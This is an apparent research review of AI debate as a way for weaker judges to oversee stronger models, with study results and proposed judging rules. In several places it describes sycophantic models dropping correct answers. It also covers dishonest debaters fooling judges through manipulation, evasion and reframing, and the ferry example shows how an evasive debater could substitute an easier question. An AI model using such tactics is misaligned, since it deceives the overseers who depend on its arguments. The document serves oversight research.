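Language models can also abandon a correct answer because somebody doubts it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Two 2023 papers documented it in the models of the time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt and asked whether they were sure. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' answers on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate.

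Those models are several generations old, so we can't use the 46% to estimate how often a current debater would give way. Debaters are also usually told to defend a position, but those models were answering a user and had no such instruction. Carro and colleagues told their debaters never to concede, which should make changed answers rarer on both sides. An honest debater would then be less likely to drop a correct answer under pressure, but also less likely to correct a mistake.

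Premise (D) depends on the difference between how often a model changes its answers when it is right and how often it does so when it is wrong. A model that changes its answers equally often in both cases, whether half the time or never, gives the judge no help. An experimenter could measure the difference by having one model defend the true answer to each question in some debates and the false answer in others, with equally tough questioning each time. The experimenter would also need to count open corrections separately from unacknowledged changes of meaning, since a judge might learn to treat them differently.

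Training could also remove any initial difference in how often honest and dishonest debaters change their answers. If judges punish changed answers, both debaters have a reason to stop changing them, and an honest debater might learn to defend its mistakes. Punishing only lies avoids this, as long as the judge can tell a lie from a mistake.

### Whether a caught lie should decide the debate

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a proven lie decides the debate, because judges must assume that at least one debater never lies. The same assumption lets judges accept any claim both debaters agree on. If judges count only lies, and honest debaters never lie, then *h* in the formula is zero. Accuracy is then 0.5 + *nd*/2, so a judge who catches a lie in 80% of debates will be right 90% of the time.

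The team knew that the assumption might be false, since both debaters could be lying. They argued that this wouldn't change the best strategy. If judges favour honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, then honesty is the best strategy, however judges decide between two liars. But debaters play poorly when training begins, and the team hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect that stage.

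The assumption also leaves open how judges should treat honest mistakes. When Ana said that fog had delayed the ferry, she was wrong but not lying. A judge who can't see the log might not know the difference, especially if Ben calls it a lie. If judges treat every false statement as a lie, *h* is no longer zero, and they must again rely on a difference between the two sides.

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (July 2020), Abram Demski questioned how much a judge should conclude from catching a debater in a lie. He considered a judge who favours the answer that seems most likely to be true. Early in training, both debaters argue badly, so catching one in a lie is weak evidence that the other has the right answer. Late in training, the judge has learned to expect the truth from the debater who answers first, and may dismiss a false statement by that debater as a slip with no bearing on the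 answer. Demski worried that a judge who sincerely tries to pick the right answer may therefore fail to reward the debater who exposes a lie.

He then tried a stricter rule, under which the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses. He rejected this too, because it rewards saying as little as possible. In his example, the debaters have to add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. One debater claims that the total is 92 and refuses to explain. The other says it is 91, made up of 50 from the first half of the list and 41 from the second. The second debater has made the kind of argument that debate is supposed to encourage, but has given its opponent more statements to attack than the first, who has said almost nothing. This is a serious problem for a judge trying to spot evasion, because the rule would encourage debaters to dodge questions.

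Paul Christiano, who had worked on the OpenAI debates, replied that judges should consider how much debate is left. If time remains and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time left. If no time remains, the judge should make a best guess. Under this rule, a debater who gives reasons beats one who gives none, unless the opponent challenges the reasons. The debater who said 92 would have to dispute one of the two smaller sums, and the debate would move on to that sum, repeating the process until it reached two numbers that the judge could add.

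Christiano's rule discourages silence, but it depends on the debaters being good enough to challenge false statements. He accepted that they would not be good enough early in training. Even late in training, an unchallenged statement shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by disputing it. How much a judge can infer from this is, in his words, "basically the open research question".

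He also explained how the team would handle a false claim that was only part of the argument. Under the 2019 rules, once the debaters disagreed about a smaller claim, the result of that dispute decided the whole debate. The team was planning to return the debaters to the original question after the smaller dispute. They could then make new arguments or concede, but a debater who had made an untenable claim would still be penalized for it. This largely answers Demski's worry about irrelevant lies, because a judge could punish a lie without handing the liar's opponent the whole debate. In the ferry debate, Ana might receive a small penalty over the fog but still win because of the log.

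Demski agreed with another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, that his concerns about a sincere judge are much smaller if each debater must defend an assigned answer, as in most debate experiments. The judge then has no reason to trust the first speaker more, and when only two answers are possible, showing that one is false establishes the other. But a debater may still lie about something that doesn't affect the answer, so even here a judge should ask how much of the case depends on the lie.

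Samuel Bowman, then working with researchers at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, proposed a stricter standard of proof in the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The judge should stay at 50-50 unless there is a fully satisfactory reason to believe one answer. Bowman was willing to leave many debates unsettled so that the verdicts judges do give could be trusted. Under this standard, a judge who catches Ben in a contradiction still needs good evidence that the ferry was late, such as the line in the log that puts it at the quay at twenty past nine.

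Withholding some verdicts can make a weak signal more reliable. The judge in the first example, with *d* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.2, was right in 70 debates out of 100, but decided 44 of the 100 by tossing a coin. If the judge gives a verdict only when exactly one side has changed an answer, 48 of the 56 verdicts are right, or 86%. With *d* still at 0.6, the judge would reach 90% if *h* fell to about 0.14. That is far easier than achieving a gap of 0.8 between *d* and *h*, although Bowman would still want more evidence than a changed answer.

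Bowman acknowledged that his standard of proof overlaps with debate's other safeguard, an opponent who criticises every argument. In principle, a judge who accepted only conclusive arguments wouldn't need an opponent. He wanted both because he didn't trust people to always recognise a conclusive argument.

His standard has a drawback when the verdicts also serve as rewards. In his set-up, a judge who is 75% confident in one answer gives its defender a small reward and the other debater a small penalty. At 50-50, presumably neither gains or loses anything. A dishonest debater who expects to lose would therefore prefer an unsettled debate, and could try to get one by dodging questions or keeping a word's meaning unclear. Combining Bowman's standard with Christiano's penalty might prevent this. The judge could decline to say when the ferry left and still penalize Ben for refusing to say what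 he meant by "departed".

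## How accurate human judges of debates have been

Since 2022, several teams have measured how often people choose the correct one of two answers after reading a debate. Their results range from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 88%. People did best when the debate quoted a text that settled the question and they could trust the quotations.

### Debates about a text the judge can read

The two earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. The writers didn't reply to each other, and nobody could question them.

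The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could look at the whole story and check any quotation by clicking on the snippet, which took them to its place in the text. In some rounds they saw only the story, in others the story and the snippets, and in others the arguments as well. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the snippets. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

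The time limit probably wasn't to blame. In a pilot, allowing 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference, and in the main experiment workers who saw the arguments typically answered after 57 seconds. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but mistrust was unrelated to how well they did.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed to help because neither side addressed the other's case, so they added a round of rebuttals in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten professional writers rebutted the existing arguments and earned a larger bonus if they got a judge to choose a wrong answer. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could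 abstain. As before, they had limited time with the story and could not question the writers.

Judges who saw only the story and the snippets were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained in the remaining cases. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Excluding abstentions, judges were right 81% of the time without the debate and 78% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, both groups were right in 83% of their verdicts.

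These judges were already right four times out of five, which left little room for a debate to help. The experiments tested whether arguments help someone who can look at the evidence, if only briefly. Debate is meant for supervising AI when the judge can't look at the evidence at all.

### Judges who depend on the debaters

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their participants were 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The judge could ask questions between rounds, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. The study had no group that judged without a debate, but judges were nearly undecided at the start. In 91% of the debates, they gave each answer a probability between 45% and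 55% before reading anything.

Human judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because the debaters doubted some of the official answers. Judges came fairly close to this limit after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

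Certified quotations can't fully explain how accurate judges were in debates. Consultants quoted more new material per round than debaters did (402 characters versus 362), and consultancies lasted longer, yet judges did worse in them. Consultants who argued for the false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A genuine quotation can mislead by leaving out the sentence that matters, but in a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply it.

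When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters. It was also unconvincing as a dishonest consultant, since judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the false answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the true one.

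Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly 25 debates that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what went wrong in each. Many had more than one fault.

| What went wrong | Share of the debates with wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
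| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |
| The judge ended the debate just after switching sides | 8% |
| The honest debater said something false and was exposed | 8% |
| The question turned on a slight difference in meaning | 8% |

Some of these faults would be easy to prevent. Requiring judges to wait one more round would stop them from deciding before anyone can reply. Better debaters would presumably leave out less evidence, but better dishonest debaters might also mislead judges more often.

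Two of the faults are directly relevant to whether a judge can spot a dishonest debater. In about one in five of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to respond to the opponent, which is what one would expect from a debater who is dodging. Michael and colleagues don't report how often dishonest debaters failed to respond. In about two debates, the honest debater made a false statement, the opponent exposed it, and the judge ruled for the wrong answer.

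The second fault is a case where premise (D) fails. Nobody had told the judges to punish lies, but they usually ruled firmly against a debater caught in an obvious one. This led to mistakes when a dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, and when an honest debater had misread the story. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

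Judges varied a lot in skill. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Judges were also too sure of themselves. When they gave an answer a probability of 95% or more, they were right 88% of the time.

The comparison with consultancy is weakened by its timing: the researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but only devised consultancy in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. They ran partial checks for this, but a later experiment with AI debaters compared debate and consultancy more cleanly.

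### Questions from the judge and trusted quotations

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of stories and questions, but their debaters were AI models. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used another copy of the model to choose the one most likely to convince a judge. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotations.

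Researchers recruited 30 judges for "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" and kept 21 after a training and test phase, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. After weeks of practice, the judges gave 953 verdicts on a final set of 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

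Human judges were right 88% of the time, just short of the 90% that the team at OpenAI had hoped for. When Khan and colleagues counted only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, judges of finished transcripts were right 94% of the time. These verdicts covered 65% of the questions.

This is also the only one of these studies to compare human judges who read a finished transcript with judges who could question the debaters. The second group could ask for clarification after a round, point out what confused them or direct a question at either debater. The two groups were equally accurate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

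One possible explanation is that the opponent had already asked what the judge would have asked, and another is that judges did not know what to ask for. The most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because of badly chosen quotations, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't name the missing passage. The judges also had only three rounds in which to ask, and the live debaters could shape their replies to suit their case.

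Results from consultancy also suggest that asking questions does little to protect a judge from being misled. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could question a consultant for as many rounds as they liked, but dishonest consultants still fooled them 40% of the time. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right evidence, but the judge had to think of the right question. In a debate, the opponent has the knowledge and the motive to raise the point.

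The evidence that trusted quotations help is better, although nobody has compared human judges of debates with and without them. Khan and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was least accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could quote but not argue. Its accuracy was in between when they could do both, because a debater defending a false answer can mislead a judge more easily with its own words than with true quotations. This matches Parrish and colleagues' finding that snippets helped people and arguments did not.

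Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story, and the judge could not find out. They also say that their models had been trained to be honest, and that early versions often conceded when told to defend a false answer. They reduced this with better prompts and more plausible false answers, but a model more willing to deceive might have fooled the judges more often.

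### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a topic on which people already have strong beliefs. They asked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims as true or false. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones.

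Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either one after each round. The researchers gave the models reference sources to cite. A citation is weaker evidence than a certified quotation, because the judge still relies on the debater's account of the source. Each judge gave a verdict before and after the session. After excluding poor-quality responses, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

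| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It differed most clearly from consultancy among people with mainstream views, who were talked out of correct answers in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. Among the sceptics, debate's final advantage of 4.7 points over consultancy could be due to chance.

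These judges could also question the consultant, but when a judge from either group started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Hearing from an opponent protected judges from being misled better than being able to ask questions did.

Carro and colleagues published a larger study of prior beliefs in October 2026, with 507 participants across five conditions. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief. The debaters had no source text to quote from, so judges had nothing to check. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and judges read the finished debate without asking questions.

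Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Some of the rise with debate may only reflect the low starting point. If a debate only made people doubt their first answer and guess again, a group that started at 41% would still rise towards 50%. The reported percentages fit a group of about 90 people, and in a group that small, guessing could produce a score of 57.6%.

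Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues put judges into groups and gave more weight to the more confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who had read a debate did not benefit from discussing it with one another, as they were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

### Detective stories with a manipulative side

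In the same month, Liu and colleagues at Brown University published the least encouraging result so far, from their study of manipulative debating styles. The study used four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought them guilty.

In every debate, each side gave three speeches, first describing the events, then making its accusation, then answering the other side. The debaters had to stick to the story's facts but could interpret them however they liked. Judges saw the debate but not the story, so they couldn't check quotations, and they couldn't question anyone.

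In its last two speeches, the manipulative side used one of four techniques: padding, needless jargon, a fallacy (such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came earlier), or anchoring (repeatedly returning to facts the judge saw first).

For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, with two versions of each technique on each side, for a total of 68 debates. They recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each, and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Participants received $4.50, plus $0.50 if they identified the side accusing the real culprit.

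The manipulative techniques moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker's side when that side was manipulative (66.9%) and when its opponent was (49.7%). Padding had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, and fallacies the smallest, at 7.1, but there were too few judges per technique to show that any of them worked on its own.

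The average gain from manipulation seems to come from debates in which the second speaker used it. In ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time. Compared with that baseline, first speakers had no visible gain from manipulation, while second speakers gained about 21 percentage points. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the techniques mostly cancelled out the first speaker's advantage.

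#### Accuracy with and without manipulation

Of the 369 participants, 190 (51.5%) picked the real culprit. Accuracy was close to what guessing would produce, both in the ordinary debates (37 of 72), where neither side used a manipulative style, and in the manipulated ones (153 of 297). The manipulation changed who won, but it helped the truthful side as often as the lying side, so average accuracy stayed about the same.

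Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they can't separate the effect of order from that of the stories, because the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the stories where it spoke second. The story in which only 29% were right may have been harder. The researchers would have to run each story in both orders to find out.

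#### Confidence and noticing the manipulation

Confident judges were no more accurate than others. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. They were also slightly more likely to side with the manipulative debater, though the evidence for that is weak. Experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't improve accuracy, and neither did familiarity with the technique used.

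The 30% of judges who correctly named the manipulative side may include many lucky guesses. In the manipulated debates, 55% of judges reported noticing biased behaviour, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary debate. Of the 164 judges who reported it in a manipulated debate, 88 (54%) named the right side, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

People who correctly named the manipulative side were also about as accurate as everyone else, picking the real culprit 52% of the time compared with 51%.

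The kind of evidence people relied on may have mattered more. People whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which marks from pointed heels in a carpet reveal the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16. Many of the others suspected a colonel whose suit had large pockets. In a different story, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

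#### Limits of the experiment

Liu and colleagues first showed each manipulated debate they generated to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulative side and none switched away from it. The discarded debates would probably have moved people less, so 8.6 points is likely higher than the effect of an average attempt. On the other hand, training a debater would also reinforce whatever worked on its judge.

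The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added the manipulation, so the opponent never pointed out the padding or fallacies, which is the main reason for having one. The experiment therefore shows how people react to unchallenged manipulation, and a good opponent might well reduce the effect.

The experiment used only four stories, all about minor crimes, and Liu and colleagues point out that debates about science could go differently. They also told their models which technique to use, so the results don't show whether a model would learn these techniques by itself.

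### Why one study found 88% and another 52%

Khan and colleagues' figure of 88% and Liu and colleagues' 52% can both be right, because the judges had very different tasks.

| Study | Could judges question the debaters? | Could judges check quotations? | Right without debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | No | Yes, in the story | 81% | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Yes | Yes, certified by software | About 50% | 84% |
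| Khan and colleagues | In one version | Yes, certified by software | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Citations only | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | 41% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | Not measured | 52% |

Among the studies where judges couldn't read the source, accuracy was highest with certified quotations, lower with citations and lowest with neither. Accuracy was much less closely related to whether judges could ask questions, which made no difference in the one direct comparison. With so few studies, this pattern is only suggestive, but it agrees with what Khan and colleagues found when they took quotations away from an AI judge.

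Judges' accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader of the story who had no time limit answered correctly and found unambiguous. The dishonest debater therefore had to argue against a text that plainly supported the other side, and the honest debater could quote it. For their detective debates, Liu and colleagues chose a suspect whom readers tended to blame and stories that allowed competing interpretations. Both sides used true facts but disagreed about what they meant. Certified quotations would have helped less there, because the judge already had reason to accept the facts and still had to solve the puzzle.

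They also made the two sides equally polished. An AI model scored both sides of every debate for qualities such as evidence and argument, and the researchers had debates rewritten until each side scored at least 27 out of 30. This made for a fair test of manipulative style. But debate is meant to make a false case look worse than a true one under attack, and rewriting the weak cases may have removed some of that difference. Khan and colleagues' experiment had no such rule, and its models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer.

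Training and incentives probably also explain part of the gap. Khan and colleagues selected their judges and gave them weeks of practice. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges on a leaderboard and told them the correct answer after every debate. Participants in the detective study did one practice round and judged one debate, with fifty cents at stake. But good judges aren't enough, because Parrish and colleagues also selected their best judges for the two-turn experiment and still found no benefit.

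Length seems to matter less. Khan and colleagues' debates had at most 900 words, and Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000. Carro and colleagues' debates were shorter, at up to 600 words, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat. But Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each session and still reached only 70% accuracy. Very short debates are risky, though, because a judge who stops after one round never hears either side answer the other.

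Differences in what judges could check may also explain why their confidence predicted accuracy in some studies but not in others. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, compared with 61% overall, and Khan and colleagues saw a similar improvement. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain, and Liu and colleagues' most confident judges did no better than chance. A trainer who wanted to keep only confident verdicts would first need to test whether confidence predicts accuracy for the kind of question being judged.

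### What nobody measured about changed answers

None of these studies counted how often debaters changed an answer or dodged a question, or tested whether judges noticed. Debaters in each study had to defend an assigned answer throughout, so they could change only the claims they used to support it. Khan and colleagues report only the accuracy of the verdicts in their debates with questions from the judge, not how often a debater's reply answered the question.

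The debaters in Liu and colleagues' study could hardly have changed their answers, because the researchers had fixed the content of every speech in advance. Nine of the 242 written explanations did mention an inconsistency, and all nine judges were right about the culprit. But all nine had read the easiest story, where the main clue is a contradiction in a suspect's account. The suspect, a mother, says that her missing son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, although it was in his locker at school. The judges were probably responding to her contradiction rather than to anything a debater did.

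The formula for a judge who relies on changed answers needs three numbers: how often dishonest debaters change an answer, how often honest ones do, and how often the judge notices. These studies report none of them. The first two could perhaps be estimated from the debates that Michael and colleagues have released. Someone who didn't know which side was honest could go through all 154 debates between people and mark each question a debater left unanswered and each claim a debater later altered. Measuring the third would require new judges, who would have to mark the same things as they read, before giving a verdict or learning the correct answer.

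## How accurate weaker AI models are as judges

Training by debate needs many thousands of verdicts, so AI models would probably have to give most of them. After reading a debate, the best AI judges in recent experiments were right 96% of the time and the worst less than half the time. None of the debaters in these experiments had trained against their judge, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

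### Debates with and without an information gap

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, debaters and judges saw the same material.

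Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. But they did clearly better with debate than without help only when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, and judges who could read the article themselves did not need the debate. On the other tasks, debate helped slightly or not at all. The debaters were useful mainly for passing on information the judge lacked.

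When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent who argued against that answer made judges much less likely to accept wrong choices, but also slightly less likely to accept right ones.

Carro and colleagues tested newer models on their debates about little-known technologies, where no one had a source text to quote.

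| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. These models had less room to improve than the human judges, who started at 41%. When the researchers instructed the AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, the five larger models started at 50–54% accuracy and finished at 51–61%. Debate often failed to correct the false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. A model told to believe something may only be following instructions, so it is a poor substitute for a person who is sincerely wrong.

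Using several judges helped only if they were different models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In seven-judge panels that mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues studied a different kind of debate, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it is correct and why. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker model decides whether to accept the solution. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win.

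The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution, so the debaters had no extra information, but they were better at the tasks. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

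Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which gives a low score to a judge who simply accepts everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Here are two judges with the same accuracy:

| | Accepts everything | Rejects some solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 70 | 50 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0 | 20 |
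| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each score is 2*r*/(2*r* + *e*), where *r* is the number of right verdicts on that kind of solution and *e* is the judge's total number of errors. The judge who accepts everything scores 140/170, or 0.82, on correct solutions and zero on wrong ones. The other judge scores 0.77 and 0.57.

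Julian Michael, who led the earlier study at New York University, objected that macro-F1 may favour debate because the score is higher when judges divide their verdicts more evenly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40, even though neither can tell which solutions are correct.

Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect explained only about one point of a 14-point gain on the programming problems. Plain accuracy also rose significantly wherever they had reported a benefit, but the gains were smaller, between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points.

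### The capability threshold

The results in macro-F1 were:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution alone | With the proposer's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
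| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Judges of full debates were right 92% and 81% of the time on the puzzles, and 88%, 83% and 78% of the time on code.

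Elasky and colleagues count five successes among the eight rows by comparing debate with open consultancy, where the judge reads the proposer's defence but hears from no critic. The gpt-oss result in mathematics is a weak success because the proposer's defence made the judge less accurate, and debate only restored the accuracy the judge had with the solution alone.

They conclude that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability, which varies with the task. Below that level, the judge summarises the critic's argument instead of checking it. To measure this, they had a version of Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning. On code, gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 31% in debate. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%, while the judges that benefited from debate nearly always checked. No person has yet confirmed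 these classifications, though a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss easily.

The critic must also be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. On code, the critics in the two unsuccessful pairings were no better than their judges. These judges also did little checking, so we can't tell which of the two prevented an improvement. A judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't show whether it is capable enough to benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of the puzzles but judged debates about them well, whereas gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems but gained nothing from debates about them.

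Debate can also help less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge in the programming debates, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3, because the larger model did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate.

Elasky and colleagues suspect that even the successful judges largely accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. In the debates between the Qwen3.5-122B models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably makes more mistakes on harder problems, which would account for some of the difference. The critics in these debates could choose the side they believed, whereas one that set out to mislead such a judge might succeed quite often.

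### Withholding rewards from wrong answers

Compared with consultancy, the critic mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. In the programming debates between the Qwen3.5-122B models, the judge accepted about 33% of wrong solutions, down from about 61%. It still rejected about 5% of correct ones. Accepting a wrong solution is also the more harmful error in training.

The puzzles that Opus 4.5 judged show what each part of the transcript contributed. The percentages here are shares of all the puzzles:

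| What the judge saw | Wrong solution accepted | Correct solution rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Full debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise correct solutions, but also made wrong ones more believable. The critic reversed most of this second effect. After a full debate, the judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions, slightly more than when it saw only the solution.

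### Two common failures

Judges who accepted a wrong solution to a puzzle usually did so because they had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem, which Elasky and colleagues found in 89–100% of such errors. In one case, the proposer described the missing grid as four quadrants made of copies and mirror images of the input. The judge checked the proposed grid against this description, found that it matched, and accepted it. The grid had 165 wrong cells, and one of the puzzle's own examples contradicted the description.

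An evasive debater could exploit this in the ferry debate by replacing the question with an easier one. Suppose Ben opens by saying that a ferry departs when its doors close, so the question is whether the doors closed by nine. He then quotes several entries showing that they did. A judge who adopts his framing will check only that question and find every entry accurate, and may dismiss Ana's line about the quay as irrelevant.

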